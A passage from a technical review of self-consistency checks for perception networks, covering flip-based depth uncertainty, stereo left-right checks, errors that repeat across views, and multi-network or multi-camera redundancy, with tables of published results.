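The same comparison works for depth from a single image. Flipping the copy's depth map back aligns it with the original's, and the absolute difference at each pixel serves as the uncertainty. *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation* (Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues, 2020) compares this method with others using Monodepth2, a network that learns without labelled distances. Training uses the network's depth estimates to reconstruct one image from another in the same video or stereo pair, and adjusts the network to make the reconstruction more accurate.

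To grade an uncertainty estimate, they remove the 2% of pixels with the highest uncertainty, average the error over the rest, and repeat. The error falls quickly if the uncertainty is informative. An ideal ranking would remove the pixels with the largest true errors first. The area between the actual curve and the ideal one is the AUSE (area under the sparsification error), so 0 is perfect. The AURG (area under the random gain) is the area between the actual curve and the flat line that random removal would give. The two areas add up to the whole gap between random and ideal, so the AURG divided by their sum is the share of the possible gain that a method achieves.

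The table gives results on KITTI, with each error expressed as a fraction of the true depth. The shares follow from the published areas.

| Source of uncertainty | Runs per image | Video training: AUSE | Share of possible gain | Stereo training: AUSE | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip difference | 2 | 0.044 | 21% | 0.036 | 36% |
| Dropout | 8 | 0.065 | 0% | 0.103 | −39% |
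| Ensemble of eight networks | 8 | 0.058 | 2% | 0.028 | 51% |
| Learned from reconstruction errors | 1 | 0.039 | 34% | 0.022 | 62% |
| Learned from a teacher network | 1 | 0.030 | 46% | 0.022 | 61% |

The dropout method switches off random connections in each run and measures how much the outputs vary. In the last row, a second network learns to imitate the first network's depth maps and to estimate how much its own will differ from them.

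The flip difference was better than chance with both kinds of training. With video training, it also beat dropout and the ensemble, which needed four times as many runs. Poggi and colleagues attribute the ensemble's poor result to the unknown scale, since video from a single moving camera doesn't reveal absolute distances. However, dropout did slightly better than the flip difference on the error measure that gave the most weight to large errors in metres.

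Both learned uncertainties beat the flip difference and need only a single run. Depth networks therefore follow the same pattern as classifiers once they have an output that serves as a confidence estimate. An engineer who can't retrain a network can still use the flip difference, and averaging the two depth maps also slightly improves accuracy.

### Later scores and newer networks

The mirrored copy can yield a better uncertainty estimate than the plain difference gives. In *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) calculate how strongly the squared difference between the two depth maps depends on the network's internal responses at each position, and treat pixels with large values as uncertain. This lowered the AUSE of the video-trained Monodepth2 from 0.044 to 0.029, about as good as learning from a teacher, and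 that of MonoViT, a transformer, from 0.041 to 0.028. On indoor images from the NYU dataset, AUSE fell only from 0.067 to 0.062. For Monodepth2 on KITTI, a single run of the network took 5.9 milliseconds, the flip comparison 11.8 and the gradient method 18.8.

Adding more kinds of copies didn't reliably help. The variance of the predictions across the original and four copies (flipped, grey, rotated and noisy) had an AUSE of 0.055 on KITTI, worse than the flip alone, but was slightly better than the flip on NYU.

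Hornauer and colleagues also tested the gradient method on NYU with the true depth as the reference, in place of the depth predicted from the mirrored copy. No system could do this in operation, but it lowered the method's AUSE from 0.062 to 0.020. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore comes from using the network's second output as the reference, since that output is often wrong too.

Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025) tested a more recent network, Depth Anything V2, in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*. They ran it on the original image, a left-right flip and an upside-down flip, and used the variance of the three depths as the uncertainty. They counted a depth as accurate if it was within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, and as certain if its variance was below the median for that image.

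On NYU, the smallest version of the network was accurate for 88.1% of all pixels and 90.3% of those the check marked as certain. The check marked 60% of the inaccurate pixels as uncertain, compared with the 50% expected from marking half of all pixels at random. A version that learned to output its own variance reached 85% and took 13 milliseconds per image instead of 40.

On Cityscapes, a set of street images, only 33.5% of the pixels marked as certain using flips were accurate, compared with 57.6% overall. The test probably explains part of this, because certain pixels were less accurate than pixels overall for four of the five methods with this version of the network, and for all five with the two larger versions. Variance in metres tends to grow with distance, but a two-metre error fails the accuracy test at 5 metres and passes it at 50, so distant pixels can look uncertain and still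 count as accurate.

The reversal was largest for the flips in all three versions, possibly because they included an upside-down copy. Training had included left-right flips but no upside-down street images. On aerial photographs, which have no natural top, averaging over the flips made the depth more accurate in all three versions.

Most of the other evidence on current networks consists of example images. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025) shows a flip comparison for the depth network Depth Pro, with disagreement concentrated at object edges and in foliage. *Leveraging Geometric Prior Uncertainty and Complementary Constraints* (2026) combines left-right and upside-down flips and shows an example in which the uncertainty closely resembles the true error. Neither illustration shows how common its result is. *UfM* (2026) compares one network's depth estimates for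 the same objects as a robot's camera moves past them, so it needs no altered copies.

### When both outputs are 4 metres off

Suppose a wall stands 20 metres away, and a network outputs 24.1 metres for the original image and 23.9 for the mirrored copy. The outputs differ by only 0.2 metres, but their average is 4 metres too far. Nearly all of the error is bias that both outputs share, so comparing them doesn't reveal it.

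At another pixel, the true depth is 40 metres and the outputs are 41.5 and 38.5. They differ by 3 metres, but their average is correct. A system that discards the pixels with the largest flip difference would remove this pixel's correct distance and keep the wrong one.

Training a network to predict its own flip agreement would preserve this mistake. *LangDepth* (2026) trains a network this way, using the target $\exp(-|\ln d_a - \ln d_b|/0.15)$, where $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the two depths and 1 means perfect agreement. The target would be 0.95 for the wall and 0.61 for the pixel with the correct average.

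An error like the one at the wall may not show up in benchmark scores if it affects the whole image. Poggi and colleagues rescale the depth maps of video-trained networks before scoring them. If a network overestimates every distance by 20%, rescaling removes the error, so the AUSE can be excellent even though every obstacle would be closer to the car than the network estimates.

The AUSE also depends only on the order of the uncertainties, so halving all of them leaves it unchanged. In *Calibrating the Uncertainty of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth without Labels*, Kim and Huang (2026) therefore divided the actual depth error by the predicted uncertainty. The ratio should be 1, but on KITTI it ranged from 0.6 to 6. At a ratio of 6, the typical error is 3 metres when the stated uncertainty is half a metre, which matters if a car uses that uncertainty to set its safety distance.

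They correct the size of the uncertainties by multiplying them all by one constant, which they measure by comparing the network's depths with those from a stereo pair. For 16 of 17 uncertainty estimates, the constant was within 8% of the one they obtained from true depths. However, no single constant could correct the flip differences in the example. Multiplying by 20 would raise the wall's uncertainty from 0.2 to the correct 4 metres, but it would also raise the other pixel's from 3 to 60 metres.

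### The left-right check in stereo matching

A stereo pair can expose the error at the wall because it measures distance from geometry. With the KITTI cameras, an object at 20 metres has a disparity of 19.4 pixels, and one at 24 metres has 16.2. Stereo matching finds the disparity by searching the same row of the other image for the most similar patch. This search also makes mistakes, and the left-right check is a common way to find them. *Confidence Inference for Focused Learning in Stereo Matching* (2018) credits the check to Egnal and colleagues.

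Unlike a stereo check on detected objects, it compares two disparity maps:

1. For each pixel in the left image, find the best match in the right image. This gives the disparity $d_L$.
2. For each pixel in the right image, find the best match in the left image. This gives $d_R$.
3. From a left pixel at position $x$, go to the matching right pixel at $x - d_L(x)$ and look up its disparity.
4. Reject the pixel if $|d_L(x) - d_R(x - d_L(x))|$ exceeds a threshold, such as one pixel.

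The table follows three left pixels at $x = 500$, with invented disparities:

| What the pixel shows | $d_L$ | Matching right pixel | $d_R$ there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A poster on a wall | 19 | 481 | 19 | kept, correct |
| A spot hidden from the right camera | 10 | 490 | 7 | rejected |
| One of many identical fence posts, true disparity 19 | 31 | 469 | 31 | kept, wrong |

A spot hidden from one camera has no correct match in that camera's image, so the search picks a wrong patch, and the search back from that patch usually finds a better match elsewhere. For this reason, *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Depth Estimation* (2020) recommends the check for detecting occlusions, which are common beside nearby objects. If a pedestrian stands 20 metres away in front of a wall at 60 metres, one camera sees a strip of wall about 13 pixels wide that the pedestrian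 hides from the other. The check also rejects many accidental mismatches on plain surfaces, where the two searches tend to pick different patches.

Repeated texture and reflections can both defeat this check. If fence posts are 12 pixels apart in the image, both searches can match the wrong post, one over, and still agree. The fence then appears about 12.5 metres away instead of 20. If a glass front 10 metres away reflects a car parked 15 metres in front of the glass, both searches may agree on a disparity that corresponds to 25 metres, which is correct for the reflected car but wrong for the glass.

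Unlike a plain depth network, stereo matching provides a kind of confidence in its first search. It calculates a matching cost for every candidate disparity, and the gap between the two lowest costs is similar to a classifier's margin. Poggi, Kim and colleagues (2021) review many such measures in *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era*. Several candidates for the fence posts have almost equal costs, so a small gap can flag the error that the left-right check misses. A hidden spot may match one wrong patch clearly better than any other, and then only the second search reveals the mistake. The reflected car can pass both tests because it has a clear and consistent match in the two images.

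## Errors that repeat in every view

An altered copy or a second camera changes the pixels the network receives, but not the network's weights or the object. An error that comes from the weights or the object is therefore likely to recur in every view. In the model of one network on two views, $\theta$ is close to 1 for scenes that produce such errors. The most thoroughly measured cause is a training set in which some classes are much rarer than others.

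### Retinal scans and a skewed training set

Kalita and Singh tested their seven frozen networks on OCTMNIST scans, which belong to four classes: healthy retinas, abnormal blood vessels, fluid in the centre of the retina, and drusen, which are small deposits beneath it. The networks classified only 57% to 66% of the test scans correctly, but they kept the same label under 91% to 94% of the alterations. Excluding the 2° rotation, which has no effect on these scans, the figure is 90% to 92%.

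One of these networks, ResNet-18, misclassified 37% of the scans, but an effective alteration changed its label only about 10% of the time. Comparing each scan with one such altered copy could therefore have exposed at most 28% of the errors, even if every label change had occurred on a misclassified scan, and many did not. Label stability had an average AUROC of 0.616 across the four convolutional networks, compared with 0.778 for confidence.

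ResNet-18 recognised only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for the rest were as stable as its other labels. Drusen made up 8% of the training scans and healthy retinas 47%, whereas the test set had equal numbers of all four classes.

A classifier's output depends both on how well an image fits each class and on how common the class was in training:

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,\pi_c$$

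Here $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability of seeing image $x$ in class $c$, and $\pi_c$ is the share of training images in that class. The training set had 5.9 times as many healthy scans as drusen scans. If only these two classes are plausible, a classifier that has learned these frequencies returns "drusen" only when $p(x \mid \text{drusen})$ is more than 5.9 times $p(x \mid \text{healthy})$. The table shows an invented drusen scan and two altered copies.

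| View | Fit to drusen relative to healthy | Probability of drusen, training frequencies | Probability of drusen, equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 34% | 75% |
| Blurred | 2.5 | 30% | 71% |
| Brightened | 3.5 | 37% | 78% |

With the training frequencies, the network returns "healthy" for all three views. The alterations change the fit slightly, but the factor of 5.9 is the same for each view.

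Software can correct for the skew without retraining the network, by adding $\ln \pi_{\text{test}} - \ln \pi_{\text{train}}$ to each class's logit. This raises the logit for drusen by 1.14 and lowers the one for healthy by 0.64. Kalita and Singh applied the correction in 33 runs with convolutional networks, and the share of drusen scans recognised rose from 14% to 53%. The average gap by which the consistency score exceeded accuracy fell from 0.264 to 0.162.

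The correction requires the class frequencies in the new data, which an operator rarely knows. When Kalita and Singh estimated them from the unlabelled scans, the gap fell only to 0.224.

The skew doesn't explain the whole gap. Kalita and Singh also tested whether the networks did badly because they had learned their features from ordinary photographs. Retraining two of them completely on retinal scans raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but gaps of 0.12 to 0.16 remained. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans had a gap of 0.206. At the point in training when its accuracy matched the frozen version's, its gap was 0.331, compared with 0.308 for the frozen version. Features learned from ordinary photographs are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and Kalita and Singh don't explain the rest of the gap.

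### Making two classes rare on purpose

The retinal networks might have struggled with drusen simply because drusen are hard to see. Kalita and Singh therefore created the same skew in CIFAR-10, where ResNet-18 normally does well. They removed most of the bird and cat images from the training set and tested the network on equal numbers of all ten classes.

| Bird and cat images kept | Birds and cats recognised | Their label stability | Overall accuracy | Gap | Gap after correction |
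|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 0.87 | 86.3% | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 10% | 48% | 0.81 | 82.1% | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| 2% | 9% | 0.82 | 74.9% | 0.175 | 0.083 |

With 2% of the training images left, the network misclassified 91% of the birds and cats, but altering an image changed the predicted label only 18% of the time. Comparing each image with one altered copy could therefore have exposed at most a fifth of these errors. Correcting for the class frequencies removed about 80% of the increase in the gap. This is stronger evidence than the retinal result because Kalita and Singh changed only the number of training images.

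They also recalculated the gap with birds and cats counting as little as they had in training. The gap fell to 0.031, below its original value, even though the network still failed on the same birds and cats. A network can therefore look fine on a test set with the same skew as its training set.

A class absent from training is the extreme case. A classifier has no label for it, so its answer is wrong in every view. A detector may treat the object as background in every view, and then even a stereo check has no box to flag.

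### A consistent network that has barely learned

Kalita and Singh's barely trained network, described earlier, shows that stable labels don't require good training. It made more than twice as many errors as the fully trained version, but its label stability was 0.909, against 0.943. A score based on total variation differed even less between the two, at 0.937 against 0.942.

The network's low confidence suggests that its logits were small. Dividing all of a network's logits by ten makes the probabilities nearly equal, but also divides the margin and the displacement by ten, so the same alterations change the same labels. Checking label stability therefore can't detect this fault.

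The scores did expose another faulty network, which kept 90% dropout switched on during the test. It was right on only 43% of the images, and its label stability was 0.249. The random dropout made its answers vary from run to run, whereas the barely trained network gave steady answers with far too little confidence. That underconfidence is obvious on labelled images, where the barely trained network's accuracy is about three times its average confidence.

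### Labels and backgrounds

Repeated errors can also come from the labels. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) points out that the training data of vision-language models contain labelling mistakes and subjective descriptions, which are hard to remove completely from such large collections.

Suppose annotators labelled everyone on an electric scooter as a cyclist. A network trained on these labels returns "cyclist" for the original image, the mirrored copy and the second camera's image, so the monitor detects no disagreement. If the same annotators labelled the test set, the test also counts the answer as correct. The error may matter in driving, since a scooter moves differently from a bicycle.

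Misleading backgrounds can also cause errors that repeat across views. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* mentions that models pick up habitual associations, such as cats sitting on couches, and may then describe things an image doesn't show. A model with this association may mistake a small dog on a couch for a cat. Mirroring, blurring or darkening the photograph leaves the couch in place, so the mistake may repeat. Cropping out most of the couch could expose the error, as could a camera angle that puts a different background behind the dog. The two cameras of a stereo pair are usually too close together for their backgrounds to differ much.

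Another of its examples is the association between bananas and yellow. If a model relies on this association and describes a green banana as yellow, it will make the same mistake on a mirrored or blurred copy. If software instead shifts all the colours so that green becomes blue, the correct answer changes, and a model that still answers "yellow" probably isn't using the colour in the image.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

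An unfamiliar viewing angle can also make a network fail on a common object. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed people and networks 51 everyday objects, upright and rotated. Each answer was a choice between two labels, so guessing would be right half the time.

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
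| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The vision networks lost over 30 percentage points, while people lost nothing. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick. Ollikka and colleagues suspect that its thin legs caused the error, whereas people recognised the overall structure. The three vision-language models have since been superseded, and Gemini's result shows that the weakness isn't inevitable.

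The test is harsher than everyday use because another network, EfficientNet, had already failed on almost half of the rotated images. The five networks averaged 80.0% accuracy on the rotated images that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had not. EfficientNet failed on only 14.5% of random poses. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) also describes very large networks as quite robust to such poses.

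Mirroring, blurring or brightening the photograph doesn't show the stretcher from another side, so the feature that misled the network remains visible. Rotating the photograph turns the object only within the image plane. According to Ollikka and colleagues, networks trained on rotated photographs cope well with that kind of rotation but still have trouble when the object turns in depth. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* adds that training on enough objects in unusual poses would require collecting very many images.

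A second camera shows another side of an object, but the angle between the cameras may be too small to help. The five networks still recognised between 91% and 100% of objects turned 10° from their usual pose. If small turns around a bad pose also make little difference, a stereo pair will rarely correct an error, since its two views of a pedestrian 20 metres away differ by only 1.5°. Two surround cameras, whose views differ by roughly 22°, are more likely to correct one. Ollikka and colleagues did not measure how far an object has to turn before a network recognises it again.

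### Misreadings that survive every redrawing

It can be hard to tell whether altering a photograph has changed the correct answer. Charts avoid this problem because a program can redraw the same data with different colours, fonts and plotting software. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, used redrawn charts to count stable errors in vision-language models. They drew each chart in eight additional styles and asked a question with an exact answer. For 97 of 900 questions (10.8%), Qwen2.5-VL-7B's original answer was wrong even though at least three quarters of its answers to the redrawn charts agreed with one another. Many of these errors involved pie charts or arithmetic.

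A second check, which reworded the questions as well as changing the style, caught none of the ten stable errors it was tested on. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as high as about 26%. The errors had also been chosen because they stayed the same under restyling, which made them harder for such a check to catch.

The explanation applies to any error that depends only on the correct answer. Let $e$ turn the correct answer $y$ into the answer the network gives, and let $T'$ be the change that the alteration should cause in the answer. The comparison raises no alarm if

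$$e(T'y) = T'e(y)$$

If the correct answer doesn't change, $T'$ does nothing and both sides are $e(y)$, so the comparison can't expose any error of this kind. An alteration that changes the correct answer exposes some of them. Suppose a model reads every value in a chart 10% too high:

| Change to the chart | Correct answer | Model's answer | Answer expected from the first one | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
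| None | 50 | 55 | | |
| New colours | 50 | 55 | 55 | no |
| All values doubled | 100 | 110 | 110 | no |
| 20 added to all values | 70 | 77 | 75 | yes |

Doubling the values doesn't expose this error, but it would expose a model that always adds 5 to the correct value. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that the two changes together expose every error that multiplies the correct value by a constant, adds a constant to it, or does both. Their experiment counted answers within 5% of the expected value as matching, so it could miss small errors.

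Changing the data exposed 53.6% of the 97 stable errors and falsely flagged 14% of correct answers. The model's confidence, measured by the probabilities of the words in its answer, exposed 25.8% at the same rate of false alarms. Some changes, such as swapping two labels, were nearly useless. The swap exposed only 2 of 31 stable errors, because a model that always confuses A with B still does so afterward.

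The same can happen with road signs. If a network labels every turn-left sign "turn right" and every turn-right sign "turn left", comparing an image with its mirrored copy can't expose the error, even when the software correctly swaps the labels first. A camera monitor also can't edit the data behind a street scene the way a program can edit the data behind a chart. It can only use alterations with a known effect on the output, such as the left-right flip that exposes boxes placed too far to one side.

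### When strong agreement rules out an error

Stable errors are less of a problem if a network's wrong answers differ from one another. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) expresses this with a number $L$, where the most common wrong answer makes up at most $1/L$ of the wrong answers a network gives across the views of a scene. Even if every answer is wrong, no wrong answer can then make up more than $1/L$ of all answers, so any answer with a larger share must be correct.

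With $L = 3$, an answer that appears on more than a third of the views must be right. With $L = 1$, as when a detector misses an object, there may be only one wrong answer, and even an answer that appears on every view could be wrong. For chart questions on which the most common answer was wrong, the median of $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50 for the three models tested. At those medians, an answer would have to appear on more than 67% to 75% of the views, depending on the model, to be guaranteed right. About half of these questions would require an even higher share. The rule also applies to shares over all possible views, and eight redrawn charts give only an estimate of those.

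Agreement across redrawn charts was still informative. It predicted correctness better than the probabilities of the words in the answer for two of the three models, and about equally well for the third. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that, for questions about photographs, the stability of small, openly available models helped predict whether much larger ones were right.

Repeated errors may make up a greater share of all errors in larger models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied text-only language models. They called an error self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers to the same question all meant the same as the model's main answer. As the models grew, inconsistent errors fell sharply, but self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

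A score based on the variety of the sampled answers separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. The score dropped largely because Tan and colleagues had selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variety. The trend with size is more informative, but the experiment repeated the same question unchanged, so the result may not apply to altered images.

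### Training a network to agree with itself

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) describes consistency across altered images as both a training goal and a way to identify reliable predictions. Training for consistency may make it less useful for identifying reliable predictions, because a network that has learned to give matching outputs will produce fewer disagreements, including on images it gets wrong.

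Whether this happens depends on how the training rewards agreement. Ordinary data augmentation adds altered images with their correct labels, so each copy pushes the network towards the right answer. Wu, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentation-induced Consistency Regularization for Classification*, also penalise differences between the outputs for two altered versions of an image. In simplified form, the training minimises

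$$\text{label error} + \lambda \cdot \text{difference between the two outputs}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The first term falls only when the outputs move towards the correct label. The second also falls when a correct output moves towards a wrong one.

Training a network to agree across views could make it more accurate but make its remaining errors harder to detect by comparing views. In an invented example with 100 scenes, the network is initially wrong on half the views in each of 10 scenes and right on every view in the other 90. After training, it is right on every view in 6 of those 10 scenes and wrong on every view in the other 4.

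| Scenes out of 100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the first view | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong and exposed by a second view | 2.5 | 0 |
| Wrong and not exposed | 2.5 | 4 |

The network makes fewer errors after the training, but more of them get past the monitor. The shift-invariant transformers described earlier are the extreme case. Their answers never change under whole-pixel shifts, so comparing images shifted this way reveals none of their errors.

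Bahat and colleagues found that training two CIFAR-10 classifiers on flipped images made no meaningful difference to their flip check. This seems to contradict the argument, but they used ordinary augmentation, without a penalty for disagreement. Their result suggests that an engineer can train on flipped images and still use flips for monitoring, but it doesn't test training that penalizes disagreement.

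Their classifiers with extra training against manipulated images come somewhat closer, because that training teaches a network to give an image the same label after tiny changes. With this training, the AUROC of the flip divergence fell by about 0.01, while that of confidence rose slightly. This fits the argument, but the differences are small. The learned detector, which also uses the copies, did slightly better, so the copies may not have lost their value.

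Without using correct answers, Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model to give its own most common answer across redrawn versions of a chart. Accuracy fell in all five runs, though by varying amounts. If the most common answer is wrong, this training teaches the model to repeat it. Agreement was informative because wrong answers varied, and the training removes that variety.

Kaya and colleagues had earlier reported gains on nine benchmarks from training on a model's most common answers. Both results could hold if those answers were correct more often on the nine benchmarks than in the chart experiment. The chart experiment shows that rewarding agreement can make a model less accurate, but accuracy alone doesn't measure how well agreement separates the model's remaining errors from its correct answers.

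An engineer could test this directly by training two versions of a perception network that differ only in the penalty for disagreement, then using AUROC to compare how well self-agreement separates correct outputs from errors on labelled images. The test should include some alterations that the penalty didn't cover. If self-agreement still helped identify errors under those alterations, the engineer could use some alterations for training and reserve others for the monitor.

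## One network compared with several

A monitor can also compare the outputs of two networks. If one network misses a pedestrian because of the weights it happened to learn, a separately trained network may still find it, even in the same image. This requires training, storing and running a second network.

A system can use one network or two, and one input or two, which gives four arrangements. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* describes the three that use two networks, two inputs or both, with the example of a car that has two cameras and two classifiers for traffic signals.

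| Arrangement | What both runs share | Example of an error both can make |
|---|---|---|
| One network, the same image twice | weights, training data, image | any error of the network itself |
| One network, two images | weights, training data, scene | missing an overturned lorry, which the network never learned to recognise |
| Two networks, one image | image, often training data | missing a pedestrian hidden by dirt on the lens |
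| Two networks, two images | scene, often training data | calling a scooter rider a cyclist, as the annotators did |

If the second image is an altered copy instead of a picture from another camera, a dirty lens affects both images too.

The laboratory counts a system as failing only if both outputs are wrong, so it counts a disagreement as a success. Machida (2021), in *Using Diversities to Model the Reliability of N-version Machine Learning System*, compared the arrangements mathematically on this basis. Varying both the network and the input tended to be the most reliable, except in limiting cases. The numerical examples are hypothetical, so they don't show how large the advantage is in practice.

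A second channel has to be reasonably accurate as well as different from the first. Suppose two networks use the same main camera, each errs on 5% of scenes, and both err together on 2%. An engineer then connects one of them to a second camera with such a poor picture that this network errs on half of all scenes. Even if the errors are now independent, both networks err together on 2.5% of scenes, more than when they shared a camera.

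### Two inputs or two algorithms for reading digits

Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023), in *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, ran the same small convolutional network on each handwritten digit and on a copy shifted up by one pixel. The system released a label only if both runs agreed. A single run was right on 96.8% of digits, while 99.5% to 99.9% of the released labels were right, depending on the set-up.

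At most about 0.5% of the compared digits therefore received a wrong label that passed the check, against 3.2% for a single run. The check stopped at least roughly 85% of the wrong labels. Wakigami and colleagues don't report how many correct labels it also withheld, and they don't compare it with withholding low-confidence labels, which could also make the released labels more accurate.

The highest figure, 99.9%, comes from a test in which inputs arrived at random intervals and the system dropped about a third of the pairs. Because of the dropped inputs, the system may have compared one digit with the shifted copy of another. Each stream contained only one kind of digit, such as sevens, so the two would still be expected to receive the same label. But two different sevens are much less likely to cause the same error than a seven and its own copy, so these mismatched pairs may have made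 the check look better than it was.

*On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability* (Machida, 2019) compared several sources of variety using the same collection of digits. The three algorithms were a convolutional network, a random forest and a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap. The table shows how many of 10,000 test digits every version got wrong.

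| Versions | Digits wrong in every version |
|---|---|
| Best single classifier | 109 |
| Three different algorithms | 66 |
| Different network architectures | 29 |
| Altered inputs | 42 |

Altering the input left fewer shared errors than changing the algorithm, but more than changing the network's architecture. These counts show how many errors at least one version could correct, but not how a system would identify the correct version.

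A majority vote among three versions is one way to decide, but Machida found that it doesn't always beat the best single classifier. To see why, call the best version A and the others B and C, and assume that two wrong versions choose the same wrong label. The vote corrects A when only A is wrong, and overrules A when A is right but both B and C are wrong. It therefore beats A only if

$$P(\text{only A wrong}) > P(\text{only B and C wrong})$$

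If A is much more accurate than B and C, the vote can correct few errors, while B and C may share many. Machida therefore considers different versions useful mainly for detecting errors. A monitor can raise an alarm when A and B disagree even if B is less accurate, although a less accurate B causes more false alarms.

### Five cameras against five detectors

Nagao and Machida made a similar comparison for detectors on a simulated car. They placed one camera in the centre and four others 30 and 60 centimetres to either side, and recorded 2,000 images with each. One set-up ran YOLOv8n on images from up to five cameras. The other ran up to five detectors on the centre camera's images, starting with YOLOv8n and adding RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD in that order.

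Coverage is again the share of real objects and false detections that at least one version gets right, and certainty is the share that all versions get right.

| Versions | Coverage, cameras | Coverage, detectors | Certainty, cameras | Certainty, detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.904 | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.932 | 0.739 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.956 | 0.687 | 0.628 |

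Adding one detector raised coverage as much as adding four cameras. 9.7% of the items were wrong on all five cameras, but only 4.4% were wrong for all five detectors.

Scoring the side cameras on the objects visible in the centre image put them at a disadvantage. Nagao and Machida note that these objects may be displaced or hidden in the other views, but they do not describe moving the boxes to compensate. A car 1.8 metres wide shifts by a third of its width between two cameras 60 centimetres apart, enough to lower the IoU to the threshold of 0.5. The detector's mean average precision fell from 0.522 on the centre camera to about 0.39 at 30 centimetres and to between 0.21 and 0.24 at 60 centimetres. Some of the side cameras' apparent errors may therefore be correct detections of objects that appear in a different place in their images.

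Coverage also depended on the choice of detectors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, a newer version of the same detector, together reached a coverage of 0.855, hardly more than YOLOv8n reached on two cameras. Pairing YOLOv8n with FCOS, which has a different design, raised coverage to 0.922.

### When a weak detector improves coverage

Coverage can rise even if the second detector finds nothing new. Suppose an image contains ten pedestrians and detector A finds eight, with no false detections, so its coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Detector B finds the same eight but also reports five pedestrians who aren't there. The calculation now includes 15 items, and A counts as right about the five false ones because it didn't report them. Both detectors are wrong only about the two pedestrians they missed, so coverage rises to 13/15, or 87%.

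This may have affected the comparison of detector pairs. FCOS and SSD had the highest coverage of all 21 pairs, at 0.929. But when Nagao and Machida combined the two detectors' results by keeping every box that either one found, mean average precision was 0.551, lower than the 0.570 of FCOS alone.

To extend a pair, they recommend adding a third detector that has low certainty with both existing ones. For example, adding RT-DETR to FCOS and SSD gave a coverage of 0.947, compared with 0.941 for YOLOv11n. Low certainty can mean that a detector makes different errors or just more errors, so an engineer should count recovered objects and additional false detections separately.

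Nagao and Machida also report an older measure that counts whole images. An image counts as right only if the output contains no errors, so extra false detections can't inflate the total. The shares below, calculated from their published values, show what a second version adds to YOLOv8n on the centre camera.

| Second version | Only the original output wrong | Only the second output wrong | Both wrong | Both right |
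|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same detector, camera 30 cm to the left | 2.4% | 3.4% | 28.7% | 65.5% |
| RT-DETR, same image | 2.1% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 58.4% |

By this count, the second camera and the second detector were about equally useful. Each was free of errors on only 7% to 8% of the images where the original output contained an error. But the second detector would have caused about three times as many false alarms. Comparing outputs could also expose errors in images where both were wrong, for example if one missed a cyclist and the other missed a car. The published values don't show how often this happened.

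Using different detectors worked better than using different cameras once there were more versions. With five cameras, all five outputs contained errors in 25.8% of the images, compared with 22.9% with five detectors.

Voting also worked better with different detectors. Keeping every box from all five cameras lowered YOLOv8n's mean average precision from 0.522 to 0.387, whereas a vote among four detectors reached 0.609. RetinaNet alone reached 0.588, so switching to a better single detector would have given most of the improvement over YOLOv8n. These results all come from one simulated town, and Nagao and Machida have not yet repeated the tests on real driving images.

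### Several last layers on one network

An ensemble normally requires several complete networks. A version that needs less computation shares everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Kalita and Singh tested this version on CIFAR-10, Intel-Scene and the retinal scans, with five last layers on each of their four frozen convolutional networks.

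The ensemble's confidence separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.854, compared with 0.851 for a single last layer. The consistency score from altered copies had an AUROC of 0.786 and did worse than the ensemble's confidence in all 36 evaluations.

The small gain makes sense because all five layers receive the same features. If images of a truck and a car produce identical features, no last layer or combination of last layers can tell them apart. Layers trained on the same images also tend towards the same predictions, because a single linear layer with the usual classification loss has no separate local optima in which different training runs could get stuck.

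Kalita and Singh point out that ensembles with shared features are less varied than independently trained networks. Their result is a reason not to share features, but it does not establish how much a full ensemble would have gained.

Averaging over altered copies brought a larger gain in the same study, but that test used networks trained completely on CIFAR-10, so the two gains don't show which method is better.

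The depth experiments of Poggi and colleagues, described earlier, allow a more direct comparison. Even within this one study, whether altered copies or an ensemble worked better depended on how the networks were trained. Measured by relative depth error, the flip difference beat an ensemble of eight networks after video training but lost to it after stereo training. Dropout came last both times.

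### Separately trained networks also fail together

Two networks with the same accuracy may make the same errors or entirely different ones. Error consistency measures how much their errors coincide beyond what their accuracies would predict. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of inputs they get right. If their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on a share

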